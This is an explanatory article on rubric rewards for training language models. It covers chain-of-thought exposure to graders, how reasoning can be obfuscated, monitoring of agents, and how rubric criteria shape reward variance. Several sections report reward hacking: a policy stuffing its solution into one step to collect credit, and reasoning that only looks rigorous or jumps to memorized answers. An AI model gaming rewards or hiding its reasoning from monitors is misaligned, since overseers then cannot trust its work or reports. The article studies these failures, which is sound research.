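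OpenAI did run experiments that deliberately put pressure on chains of thought. All but one affected more samples than the accidental grading had in any released model. The reviewer found the experiments convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, but noted that rare admissions of bad intentions might respond differently. Some of OpenAI's claims also rested on evidence it didn't share. The reviewer said the findings wouldn't convince someone who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

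The affected judge therefore had access to the chain of thought, but the public evidence doesn't show that it graded the thoughts to any meaningful degree. Access alone doesn't make its scores process supervision, though the reasoning may have influenced them.

Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research reports that a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that it also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood argues that checking 100 random examples of the exact input to the reward would probably have revealed the problem. A sample of that size would miss an error affecting 8% of episodes only about once in 4,000 tries. But an earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, and the same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it.

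### What developers say judges should see

OpenAI's stated practice is now to hide chains of thought from judges, so that the thoughts remain useful for spotting misbehaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under reinforcement learning guidelines the company published on 29 September 2026, automated graders shouldn't be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI expects to revise the guidelines. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi's outline of them lists "Prevent training on chain-of-thought" as a separate item.

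The rule applies to judges whose scores become rewards, and other systems may still read the thoughts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that examine an agent's tool actions, available reasoning and full sequence of activity. When the monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A statement that "an AI system reviews the model's reasoning during training" could refer to a monitor like this, so it doesn't establish that the reasoning affects the reward.

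A policy is also weaker evidence than an inspection of the judge's inputs. Redwood Research's post about Anthropic praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its chains of thought out of training, but OpenAI's own scan later showed that some judges had been shown them. Even when the judge sees only outputs, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that rewarding those outputs can still change how a model reasons.

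## Sorting rubric criteria into result, method and presentation

A judge that can see the policy's working may still grade only the answer, so the second check is what each criterion grades. A criterion is a *result criterion* if a judge could decide whether it is met from the conclusion alone, meaning the claim or recommendation that a user would act on. It is a *method criterion* if the judge would have to look at how the response reached that conclusion. A *presentation criterion* concerns form, tone or required wording.

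The test applies to single criteria because most rubrics mix types. Gunjal and colleagues wanted their rubrics to cover the facts, reasoning steps and conclusions that a correct answer needs. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, instead classify whole rubrics as output-level if they assess the final response and process-level if they assess intermediate steps. They classify HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written criteria, as output-level. But a final response can include reasoning steps, so an output-level rubric can still contain method criteria.

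### Sorting real criteria

The rubric for the sodium bicarbonate question, three of whose criteria appeared in the first section's worked example, has seven criteria in full:

| Criterion | Training weight | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | 1.0 | Method |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 | Result |
| Explains why the first correction should be partial | 0.7 | Method |
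| Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 before adjusting the dose | 0.7 | Method |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 0.7 | Method |
| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis that calls for caution | 0.3 | Method |
| Mentions the risks of rapid overcorrection | 0.9 | Result or method |

The criterion about 780 concerns method, even though the judge only has to look for a number. 780 mEq is an intermediate value that the doctor shouldn't give as the first dose, and "150 mEq" alone doesn't show whether the response calculated it. The criterion is a weak test of method because a response could state the right intermediate value after faulty reasoning. If the question had also asked for the total deficit, 780 would be part of the conclusion and the same criterion would concern a result.

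The warning about overcorrection could count as a result, because a doctor would act on it, or as method, because it is the reason for the smaller dose. The weights total 5.3, and method criteria hold 64% of that total if the warning counts as a result and 81% if it counts as method. When one doubtful criterion changes the share this much, it is better to report both figures.

The wording of the warning criterion also needs checking. The published version describes a fault ("Does not mention the risks…") and has a weight of −1. But according to Gunjal and colleagues, *pitfall* criteria like this one are phrased positively, so satisfying them adds to the reward. If a judge took the published wording literally and the training code gave it a positive weight, a response would earn credit for omitting the warning.

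A criterion that rewards advice to see a doctor can be a result criterion or closer to presentation, depending on what the judge accepts. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a HealthBench conversation in which someone who feels jittery after taking cough syrup and energy drinks asks whether to worry. The rubric gives 7 points for recommending a check of the syrup's ingredients, 9 for advising a change in caffeine intake, and 9 for recommending medical evaluation. All three are result criteria because they reward the advice given in answer to the person's question. Checking the ingredients is a step for the user rather than the policy, so that criterion doesn't reward method. The medical criterion would come closer to presentation if the judge accepted any stock line about consulting a professional.

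HealthBench tags each criterion with one of five axes (accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following), but the axis alone isn't enough to sort criteria into result, method and presentation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) defines instruction following to include both using a requested format, which is presentation, and addressing a specific part of the input, which may be a result. It defines completeness to include both key steps and next actions.

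The image-based dataset of Tyagi and colleagues has a similar problem. For an image with nine labelled objects, one criterion gives 5 points for naming all nine, which concerns the result, and another gives 2 points for naming them in a particular order, which concerns presentation. In another task, the user asks for the items on a shopping receipt from cheapest to most expensive. The dataset classes that ordering as instruction following too, but it is part of the answer, so it is a result.

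Some criteria combine two kinds. One requires the response to identify a video game as *NBA 2K20* "based on visual elements" such as its graphics or interface. A response can fail by naming the wrong game (result) or by ignoring the visual evidence (method). It is best to split such a criterion in two and have the judge score each part. A criterion that isn't split should go in a separate mixed group.

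Whether a criterion concerns method or presentation can also depend on the policy. In the instructions for their rubric-writing model, Gunjal and colleagues suggest a criterion that the response present its explanation before the final answer. If the policy has already worked out the answer in a separate chain of thought, this criterion mainly concerns presentation. If the policy reasons in the response itself, the criterion also concerns method, because text written before the answer can influence the answer.

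### What *Rubrics as Rewards* found

Gunjal and colleagues built two datasets of about 20,000 questions each, one in medicine and one in science. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science rubrics, both from reference answers. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria per question. In fixed-weight scoring, essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, pitfalls 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional criteria 0.3.

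These labels show how important a criterion is, not whether it concerns the result, method or presentation. In the bicarbonate rubric, for example, both the formula and the dose are essential. Method criteria also don't always come from the reference answer. For one science question, the reference answer is only "Boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene," but the rubric also requires an explanation based on polarity and an analysis of the chemicals' properties, which o3-mini must have taken from the question or its own knowledge.

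The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using GRPO with 16 responses per question and gpt-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the medical models on HealthBench and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

In their best method, the judge read the whole rubric and returned one mark. This method outperformed a judge that gave an overall mark without a rubric, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. Its advantage over a judge that compared each response with a reference answer was small. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, worked less well than criteria written for each question.

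A smaller experiment compared kinds of rubric. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, with no judge | 20.4% |
| Overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
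| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the improvement may come from the reference answer itself, since showing it to the judge without a rubric raised the score from 23.9% to 31.7%. Turning the answer into rubric criteria added another 4.2 points.

The study gives little evidence about whether the method criteria helped. GPQA-Diamond grades only the chosen option, and HealthBench uses another mixture of criteria. In a related test, a model trained on only the essential criteria scored 34.9%, and one trained on full rubrics scored 37.2%. The extra criteria seem to have helped, but they covered results and presentation as well as method. Removing the importance labels raised the score slightly, to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues describe the effect of weights as minimal, which is one reason not to classify a rubric by its weights.

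They remark that an answer-checking reward is a rubric reward with one criterion. If that criterion changes from "the final answer matches" to "every inference in the response is valid", the same formula rewards only method. The number of criteria doesn't matter either, since a rubric could list twenty facts about the conclusion without assessing how the response reached it. So the form of a rubric reward doesn't determine whether it supervises process or outcome.

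### Why the weights mislead

Adding up the weights of the result, method and presentation criteria can be misleading, because GRPO learns only from differences between responses to the same prompt.

Suppose a rubric has two result criteria with weights of 1.0 and 0.7, two method criteria with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and one presentation criterion with a weight of 0.3. The total is 3.0, and method criteria hold 1.0 of it, or a third. Four responses all meet the method and presentation criteria but differ in their results:

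| Response | Result (1.0) | Result (0.7) | Method and presentation (1.3) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Met | Met | All met | 1.00 | +1.39 |
| B | Met | Not met | All met | 0.77 | +0.25 |
| C | Not met | Met | All met | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| D | Not met | Not met | All met | 0.43 | −1.39 |

The method and presentation criteria add 0.43 to every reward, so they don't affect the differences between rewards. Without them, the rewards would be 1.00, 0.59, 0.41 and 0, but the advantages would be the same. For this group, the mixed rubric therefore trains the policy just as a rubric with only the two result criteria would. Under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the extra criteria would make the update smaller without changing its direction.

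*CompoWorld* (2026) writes the GRPO advantage in a form that shows why this happens. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,(c_{ij} - p_j)}{W\sigma}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is 1 if response $i$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_j$ is the fraction of the group that meets it. $W$ is the total weight and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. If every response meets the criterion, $c_{ij}$ and $p_j$ are both 1. If every response fails it, both are 0. Either way the difference is zero, and so is the criterion's contribution, whatever its weight.

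*RuACT* (2026) examined 122,768 question-criterion pairs while training Qwen3-4B on the medical data from Gunjal and colleagues. Every response in the group met the criterion in 35.69% of cases, and every response failed it in 25.19%, so about 61% of the criteria in the average update had no effect on which responses the training favoured.

Tyagi and colleagues found a similar pattern before training. They sampled responses from two models on 1,300 prompts from HealthBench and their own image dataset. Between 45% and 51% of the weight in each category was on criteria that gave no signal. The weights people assigned were essentially uncorrelated with how much the verdicts varied, and about half of the criteria with the highest weights gave no signal.

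### Measuring the share due to method

A better measure is the share of the variation in reward within a group that comes from method criteria. To calculate it, split each response's reward into three parts:

$$r_i = R_i + M_i + P_i, \qquad M_i = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{j \in \text{method}} w_j\, c_{ij}$$

$M_i$ is the part from method criteria, and $R_i$ and $P_i$ are the corresponding parts from result and presentation criteria. The variance of the reward is its covariance with itself, and covariance can be added up part by part, so

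$$\text{Var}(r) = \text{Cov}(R, r) + \text{Cov}(M, r) + \text{Cov}(P, r)$$

Dividing by $\text{Var}(r)$ gives three shares that add up to 1. The one for method is

$$S_{\text{method}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(M, r)}{\text{Var}(r)}$$

In the constructed example, $M_i$ is the same for all four responses, so the method share of the variation is 0% even though method criteria hold 33% of the weight. For the four invented responses to the bicarbonate question in the first section, method criteria hold 63% of the weight and the method share is 67%. The method criteria helped separate those responses because one omitted the formula and only one gave the explanation.

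If the verdicts on different criteria are uncorrelated, each criterion contributes to the variance of the total score in proportion to $w_j^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)$, where $w_j$ is its weight and $p_j$ is the share of responses that meet it. The factor $p_j (1 - p_j)$ is largest when half the responses pass. A criterion with a weight of 1.0 that 95% of responses meet contributes 0.0475, while one with a weight of 0.5 that 50% meet contributes 0.0625.

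Many verdicts are related. A response that applies the bicarbonate formula will usually show 780 as well, so two criteria reward much the same work. If those verdicts always agree, the pair contributes $(1.0 + 0.7)^2 = 2.89$ units of variance, compared with $1.0^2 + 0.7^2 = 1.49$ if they were independent. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) warn about this double counting and give correlated criteria less weight. However, a measurement of what a past training run rewarded should use the weights from that run.

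Result and method verdicts can be correlated, because sound working often leads to a right answer. The formula divides this overlap equally between the two. If good method tends to accompany bad results, the method share can be negative. The ratio $\text{Var}(M)/\text{Var}(r)$ leaves the overlap out, so it is worth reporting too.

For ordinary GRPO, the share for a whole run is the simple average of the shares in many groups, excluding groups whose rewards are all equal. A simple average is suitable because dividing by the standard deviation gives every remaining group advantages of the same overall size. For Dr. GRPO, the share is the sum of the groups' covariances divided by the sum of their variances, so groups with larger differences in reward count for more.

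A high method share means that method criteria largely determined which responses scored well, not that the policy received feedback on separate steps. Tyagi and colleagues call their training "outcome supervision" because each response receives a single reward that applies to every token, even though 26% of the criteria in their image dataset are about visual reasoning. In the step-feedback sense, a rubric reward used this way is outcome supervision even when its method share is 100%.

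*CriPO* (2026) also points out that adding the criteria into one score per response hides which parts earned the credit and may penalize useful behaviour. For example, if a bicarbonate answer calculates correctly but then recommends the full 780 mEq, a single score could penalize the calculation along with the recommendation.

### How the share changes during training

The method share depends on what the current policy can do, so it can change while the rubric and its weights stay the same. Here are three invented groups for the five-criterion rubric above. Every response in them meets the presentation criterion.

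| Point in training | How the four responses differ | Result share | Method share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | All fail both result criteria, but they differ on method | 0% | 100% |
| Middle | One meets everything, one meets only the heavier result and method criteria, one only the lighter ones, and one neither kind | 62% | 38% |
| Late | All meet both method criteria, but they differ on results | 100% | 0% |

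Method criteria make up a third of the weight in every group. In the middle group, method criteria alone account for 15% of the variation, result criteria alone for 38%, and the overlap between the two for the remaining 47%.

The change doesn't have to go in this direction. A policy that already gives correct answers with little explanation would start with a high method share if its explanations varied. Its share could start at zero if it never explained its answers, because criteria that every response fails give no signal.

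Published figures don't separate result criteria from method criteria, so they can't show which kind usually stops varying first. In one of Tyagi and colleagues' image-training runs, writing-style criteria varied least because the policy already met most of them before training. Visual reasoning criteria were among the most variable. These results suggest that presentation often matters less than its weight implies. They are weaker evidence about method, because some of the visual reasoning criteria also require a correct identification.

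A common reason for lost signal later in training is that the policy has learned to meet the criteria. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) looked at groups in which every response got the same rubric score and found that the responses had nearly always met every criterion. As *MetaRubric* (2026) notes, criteria that the policy has mastered keep their share of the reward under fixed weights, so adding up the weights would not reveal this loss of signal.

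Some developers change the weights during training to recover the lost signal, which also changes the method share. Tyagi and colleagues move weight towards criteria that currently separate the responses, but only within categories such as truthfulness or visual reasoning, so the balance between categories stays the same. On HealthBench, a policy based on Qwen3-4B scored 32.7% overall with this approach, compared with 29.6% with fixed weights. *CompoWorld* gives more weight to criteria that fewer responses meet. If those are mostly about results, the method share will tend to fall.

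*RuACT* treats criteria that every response meets differently from criteria that every response fails. When every response meets a criterion, a model proposes narrower versions of it, and the training code keeps up to three that distinguish between the responses. These share half of the original criterion's weight. A method criterion such as "explains the calculation" could start to matter again if it were split into, for example, checks on the units and on each substitution.

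When every response fails a criterion, the policy may be able to meet it but rarely do so unprompted. In 100 such cases, stating the criterion in the prompt raised an untrained Qwen3-4B's success rate on it from 1.13% to 91.25%. *RuACT* therefore adds the unmet criteria to the prompt of a frozen copy of the policy and trains the policy to imitate that copy's word choices. This supervision doesn't pass through the reward, so the method share excludes it, and a full description of the training has to mention it separately.

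Because of these changes, a single measurement at the start can't describe a whole run, so a developer should save the judge's verdicts and calculate the shares at several points in training. An outside reader who has only the rubric and its weights can tell which kinds of criteria the reward could depend on, but not how much each kind affected the policy.

### When the verdicts aren't simple yes-or-no marks

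Some judges give each criterion a continuous score instead of a yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies scores based on how much more probable the judge finds "Yes" than "No" when asked whether a response meets a criterion. Some criteria produce a much wider gap between good and bad responses than others. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the average gap was about 22 points, with a standard deviation of about 9. Two criteria with equal weights can therefore have very different effects on the reward.

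The covariance formula still works if $c_{ij}$ is the judge's actual score. Rescaling the scores first would be a mistake, because the aim is to describe the reward the policy received. Rescaling doesn't reliably improve the reward either. When Fan and colleagues used correct labels to give every criterion the same gap, the proportion of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% with the raw scores to 70.3% on one dataset.

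Other rewards are not sums. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats the criteria like exam questions of different difficulty and estimates a response's quality from the whole pattern of verdicts, so the effect of one verdict depends on the others. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results with a single mark, which leaves no separate verdicts to add up.

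For these rewards, a developer can rescore the same responses without the method criteria and compare the advantages. If the advantages barely change, the method criteria had little effect on that group. A large change probably means the criteria mattered, although a judge's marks can also shift because its prompt is shorter. The developer can repeat the original scoring to see how much the marks vary by chance. Removing a similar number of other criteria instead helps show how much of the change comes from the shorter prompt.

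## Rubrics that grade the reasoning itself

Some developers write rubrics made up almost entirely of criteria about the method, and the case for calling rewards process supervision is strongest for these rubrics. According to Chen and colleagues, developers usually do this to catch right answers reached by flawed reasoning, which Uesato and colleagues had measured as trace error.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

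Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied the ways in which this happens. They trained a small Qwen3 model on final answers alone and took four of its solutions to each of 170 competition mathematics problems. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics looked for *false positives*, meaning solutions with a correct answer and unsound reasoning. They found six types:

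| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero, but the solution happens to be x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalizing from a few cases | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then claims the pattern for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | After confused working, writes the correct x = 1003 with no justification | 21 |
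| Unverified assumptions | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case with the largest area | 18 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These faults aren't equally serious. A teacher might forgive a missing check that x isn't zero, but cancelling digits gives the wrong answer for most fractions.

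The researchers were most interested in miracle steps. One problem was to find every pair of functions f and g that satisfies a certain equation for all positive integers n. After two failed guesses, the policy wrote down the right pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. It checked the pair only for n = 1 before declaring it the solution.

To find out where such steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer each problem without writing any reasoning. The correct answer was among the model's 64 most probable answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other types of false positive. The model could therefore often produce the answer without the derivation that should have led to it, and a reward for correct answers would reinforce this shortcut.

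Chance can't explain these rates, even with 64 guesses. Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. The lowest rate on any of the study's four benchmarks was 33%. Mang and colleagues think memorized answers are a large part of the explanation, though they acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation. For one problem with the answer 809, the model's list also contained 807, 808 and 810, which could reflect estimation as well as memory.

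Larger models had the same fault. The researchers picked 32 problems that their small model had solved only by unsound reasoning and gave them to four leading models of 2025. Annotators judged 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini to be false positives, although o4-mini wrote so tersely that its reasoning was hard to assess.

### One score for the whole method

Mang and colleagues' remedy is the Rubric Reward Model, a judge that scores each solution against a rubric specific to that problem. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model, wrote the rubrics, each worth 10 points. Its instructions were to write criteria that describe observable actions, avoid abstract terms such as "clear thinking", and make every rubric accept any valid method.

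The instructions include a sample rubric for proving that four given points form a square. It gives 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for verifying the properties it requires, and 3 for drawing the conclusion from them. A solution that shows only that all four sides are equal can't get full marks, because the shape could be a rhombus.

The researchers kept only problems on which Gemini's answer matched the reference answer, so reference answers still influenced which rubrics they used. Gemini then scored sample solutions from 0 to 10, and the researchers trained a small Qwen3 model to reproduce the scores and serve as the training judge. The judge reads the problem, the rubric and the solution, writes an analysis, and gives a whole-number score $s$, which the training code can turn into a reward of $s/10$.

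Mang and colleagues tested the rubric reward by training two copies of the same model on the same roughly 9,000 problems, one with an answer-checking reward and the other with only the rubric reward. They call the rubric reward process-oriented, and its method share is probably high. But each solution gets a single score, so in the step-feedback sense this is outcome supervision, like the single-verdict baseline of Lightman and colleagues.

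The researchers compared the two policies on standard Pass@N and Verified Pass@N. Standard Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts has the right answer. Verified Pass@N also requires the same attempt to have reasoning that a checker accepts as sound. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, with 1,024 attempts at each, Verified Pass@N was 26.7% for the answer-trained policy and 62.6% for the rubric-trained one, or about 8 problems compared with 19. The gap between the standard and verified figures was 31.2 points for the answer-trained policy and 21.3 for the rubric-trained one. The rubric-trained policy also had a higher standard Pass@N, so grading its reasoning didn't reduce the number of problems it answered correctly.

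Gemini-2.5-Pro did the checking. It had also written the rubrics and supplied the scores used to train the judge, so the same model set the standard for both training and testing.

The types of false positive also changed. Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113, while errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. However, these counts exclude every false positive to which Gemini gave a perfect rubric score, because, according to Mang and colleagues, the rubric reward can't correct such cases. The 71% drop therefore covers only faults that the rubric could detect. If training replaced some of these with faults that earn full marks, the counts would leave out the new faults.

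Harmless errors may have risen partly because the solutions show more working. In one problem, a three-part transformation is applied six times, and the task is to find the starting point. The answer-trained policy counted each part as a whole application, so it undid the transformation only twice. It still got the right answer, because applying the transformation twice returns the starting point. The rubric-trained policy used this fact correctly, then made a slip in an unnecessary check at the end. Gemini listed faults in both solutions, but only the answer-trained policy's solution depended on luck.

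### Tying each criterion to a numbered step

A single score rewards or penalizes sound and unsound steps alike. To find out how often this matters, Xie and colleagues had a language model check the steps in 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It found that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were right.

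Their rubrics have three types of item. Some describe recommended steps, some describe known mistakes, and some offer a bonus for optional insights such as a shorter route. GPT-5 wrote the items after comparing correct and flawed solutions, so known answers influenced these rubrics as well. An item $j$ of type $\tau$ that the judge finds to apply contributes

$$\delta_j = \frac{R_\tau}{N_\tau}$$

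to the step that the judge connects it with, where $N_\tau$ is the number of items of that type in the rubric and $R_\tau$ is the total available for the type. The totals are 0.8 for recommended steps, −1.0 for mistakes and 1.0 for bonuses.

The training code adds up these contributions to get a total $d_{k,i}$ for step $k$ of response $i$. It then compares that total with the totals for the same step number in other responses to the problem. Every token in the step receives the advantage

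$$\hat{A}_{i,k} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma} + \frac{d_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $r_i$ is a reward for the whole response, with 90% of the weight on a correct answer and 10% on the required format. Its mean and standard deviation in the group are $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the same statistics for the step totals.

One of their training problems gives x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4 and asks for xy + 1/(xy). Multiplying the equations and expanding gives xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12, so the answer is 10. The rubric has three recommended steps, each worth 0.8/3 ≈ 0.27, and one known mistake, which is to forget the 2 when expanding. Suppose that four invented responses all do the expansion in step 2:

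| Response | Answer | Advantage from the answer | Rubric total for step 2 | Advantage from the rubric | Total for step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: expands correctly | 10 | +1 | +0.27 | +1 | +2 |
| B: expands correctly, then adds 2 instead of subtracting it | 14 | −1 | +0.27 | +1 | 0 |
| C: forgets the 2 | 12 | −1 | −1.00 | −1 | −2 |
| D: forgets the 2 but writes 10 anyway | 10 | +1 | −1.00 | −1 | 0 |

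With only an answer-checking reward, training would discourage B's correct expansion and encourage D's mistake. The rubric cancels both effects but doesn't reverse them.

D's miracle step is in step 3. If the judge assigns the recommended final subtraction to step 3 in every response and only A satisfies it, D gets about −0.58 from the rubric and +1 from the answer, for a total of about +0.42 on that step. Training therefore still encourages the miracle step, though less than before.

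In the step-feedback sense, the rubric part of this reward is process supervision and the answer part is outcome supervision. Neither part is foresight approval, because the judge reads the entire solution, including the final answer, before assessing any step, and credit for the answer goes to every earlier step.

Comparing steps by number also assumes that step 2 covers a similar part of the solution in each response. If one response sets up its coordinates in step 2 and another has nearly finished by then, the difference between their totals is weak evidence of which step is better.

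Xie and colleagues compared their method with a whole-response rubric reward that used the same rubrics and judge. The figures are average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training reward | 8-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.40% | 54.63% |
| Answer checking, with DAPO | 67.26% | 72.31% |
| Whole-response rubric | 68.96% | 73.06% |
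| Step-wise rubric and answer checking | 72.53% | 75.81% |

Answer checking alone produced most of the improvement over the starting model. But the step-wise reward added more than the whole-response rubric did, and it beat that rubric with each type of item used alone. The gains over the whole-response rubric were smaller for programming, at 0.2 to 1.5 points on four benchmarks.

The comparison between steps was essential. When the researchers removed it and used the raw totals, items that every response satisfied still earned credit. The policy learned to put its whole solution into step 1, which then received all the rubric credit, and average accuracy fell to 56.76%. The policy controls how its solution is divided into steps, so it can exploit that division.

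The evidence that the step-wise reward improved the reasoning is weaker than the evidence that it improved the answers. Each policy attempted the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME once, and a language model checked every step. The step-wise policy reached the right answer in 14 of 30 solutions, all without a wrong step. The whole-response policy reached the right answer in 12 of 29 solutions, 10 of them without a wrong step.

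These numbers are very small, and the untrained model also had no wrong steps in its four right answers. The checker also had the true answer and treated all previous steps as correct, so it might have accepted a doubtful step because it led to that answer.

### Grading qualities of the reasoning without steps

Some reasoning has no clear steps, such as a comparison of two replies to a customer. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, instead scored three qualities of the reasoning as a whole. Their Dimension-level Reward Model is a rubric only in a loose sense, because the same three qualities apply to every problem:

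$$R_i = 0.1\,\tilde{s}_i^{\,\text{confidence}} + 0.2\,\tilde{s}_i^{\,\text{relevance}} + 0.7\,\tilde{s}_i^{\,\text{coherence}}$$

The tildes mean that the code first puts each score on a common scale within the group. Confidence comes from the probabilities the policy gave to its own words. A ranking model estimates relevance, which is how well the reasoning fits the question, any supporting documents and the final answer. An existing reward model scores coherence by rating the reasoning as a piece of text.

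Wang and colleagues first used the score to choose training pairs. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write 20 responses to each prompt, which asked which of two replies was better. They then trained the model to prefer its highest-scoring response to its lowest-scoring one. Its accuracy on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, rose from 39.6% to 48.4%. Training on pairs of one right and one wrong answer raised it only to 43.4%.

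The reward was useful even when both responses in a pair had wrong answers, where checking the answers can't rank them. Training on these pairs gave 48.4% on MATH500 when the reward determined the preferred response, compared with 40.0% when the researchers chose it at random. The model was therefore learning something other than which answers were correct.

Whether it learned sound reasoning is less clear. Using the score to pick one of several responses to the same prompt raised the Llama model's accuracy from 67.2% to 78.6%, but the coherence score alone did almost exactly as well. The coherence score came from a model built to rate whole responses, so it may partly reflect general writing quality. Like the Rubric Reward Model, this method is outcome supervision in the step-feedback sense.

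In separate GRPO runs, the Llama model reached 38.0% on MATH500 with the three-quality reward alone, 40.8% with answer checking alone, and 45.4% with both. Wang and colleagues added the correct answer to the reasoning before the judges scored it in these runs, although they present the method as not needing correct answers. The judges' scores could therefore depend partly on whether the reasoning fitted that answer.

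### When the requested product is an argument

The distinction between result and method is hardest to apply to proofs. A proof problem usually states the conclusion in advance, so a model gets no credit for repeating it, and a script has no final answer to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a DeepSeek model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language, with a judge to grade them.

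The judge reads the problem, the proof and a general rubric. It lists any faults, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the overall logic is sound but there are minor errors or omissions, or 0 if there is a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs to train the judge, and the judge's reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is its score and $s$ is the mathematician's.

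This reward depended only on the score, so the judge could earn the full reward for rejecting a bad proof even if it had invented the faults it cited. The false-positive problem therefore applied to the judge as well.

The researchers therefore trained a second judge to check whether the faults identified in an analysis are real and justify the score. They multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's rating. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate. Those quality figures are the second judge's own ratings, so they are weak evidence by themselves.

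The policy writes a proof and then a critique of it in the same form as the judge's analysis. If the format is correct, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is the judge's score for the proof, $s'$ is the policy's score for its own proof, and $m$ is a rating of the critique from 0 to 1. With $m = 1$, the rewards are:

| Judge's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Reward |
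|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting a flaw always receives a higher reward than hiding it, but a correct proof receives a much higher reward than a flawed proof whose flaws are admitted. The reward therefore favors finding and fixing flaws before the policy finishes.

As the policy improved, its errors became harder for people to find. The researchers had the judge analyse each new proof many times and used the second judge to confirm any faults. A proof received a low score if enough confirmed analyses supported that score, and full marks if no analysis found a real fault. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

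Under the test for sorting criteria, "every step follows" is a method criterion for a proof, because a grader can't check it from the theorem alone. It is also a result criterion, because the argument is what the person asked for. Unlike a solution to a numerical problem, a proof has no separate answer that could be right while the argument is wrong.

However, only the reasoning written in the proof coincides with the result. The judge receives the finished proof but not the search that led to it. A policy may try a dozen failed ideas or begin with a guess without affecting the score, as long as the final argument is valid. The reward is therefore process supervision of the written reasoning but outcome supervision of the search. It is also outcome supervision in the step-feedback sense, because each proof gets a single score.

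Most requests for an argument don't work like this. In medical diagnosis, for example, careful reasoning from the facts about a patient can still lead to the wrong disease, so a judge that approves the full explanation hasn't established that the diagnosis is right.

### Rigour or the appearance of rigour

All four rewards depend on a judge's opinion of written reasoning, so a policy might learn to write reasoning that only looks rigorous. For example, the sample rubric for the square gives points for announcing a strategy, citing a theorem and stating the conclusion clearly, all of which a policy can do without a valid proof. When Mang and colleagues tested their training judge, 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were false positives. The judge still detected false positives better than a model that scored each step or one that only had a list of the six types.

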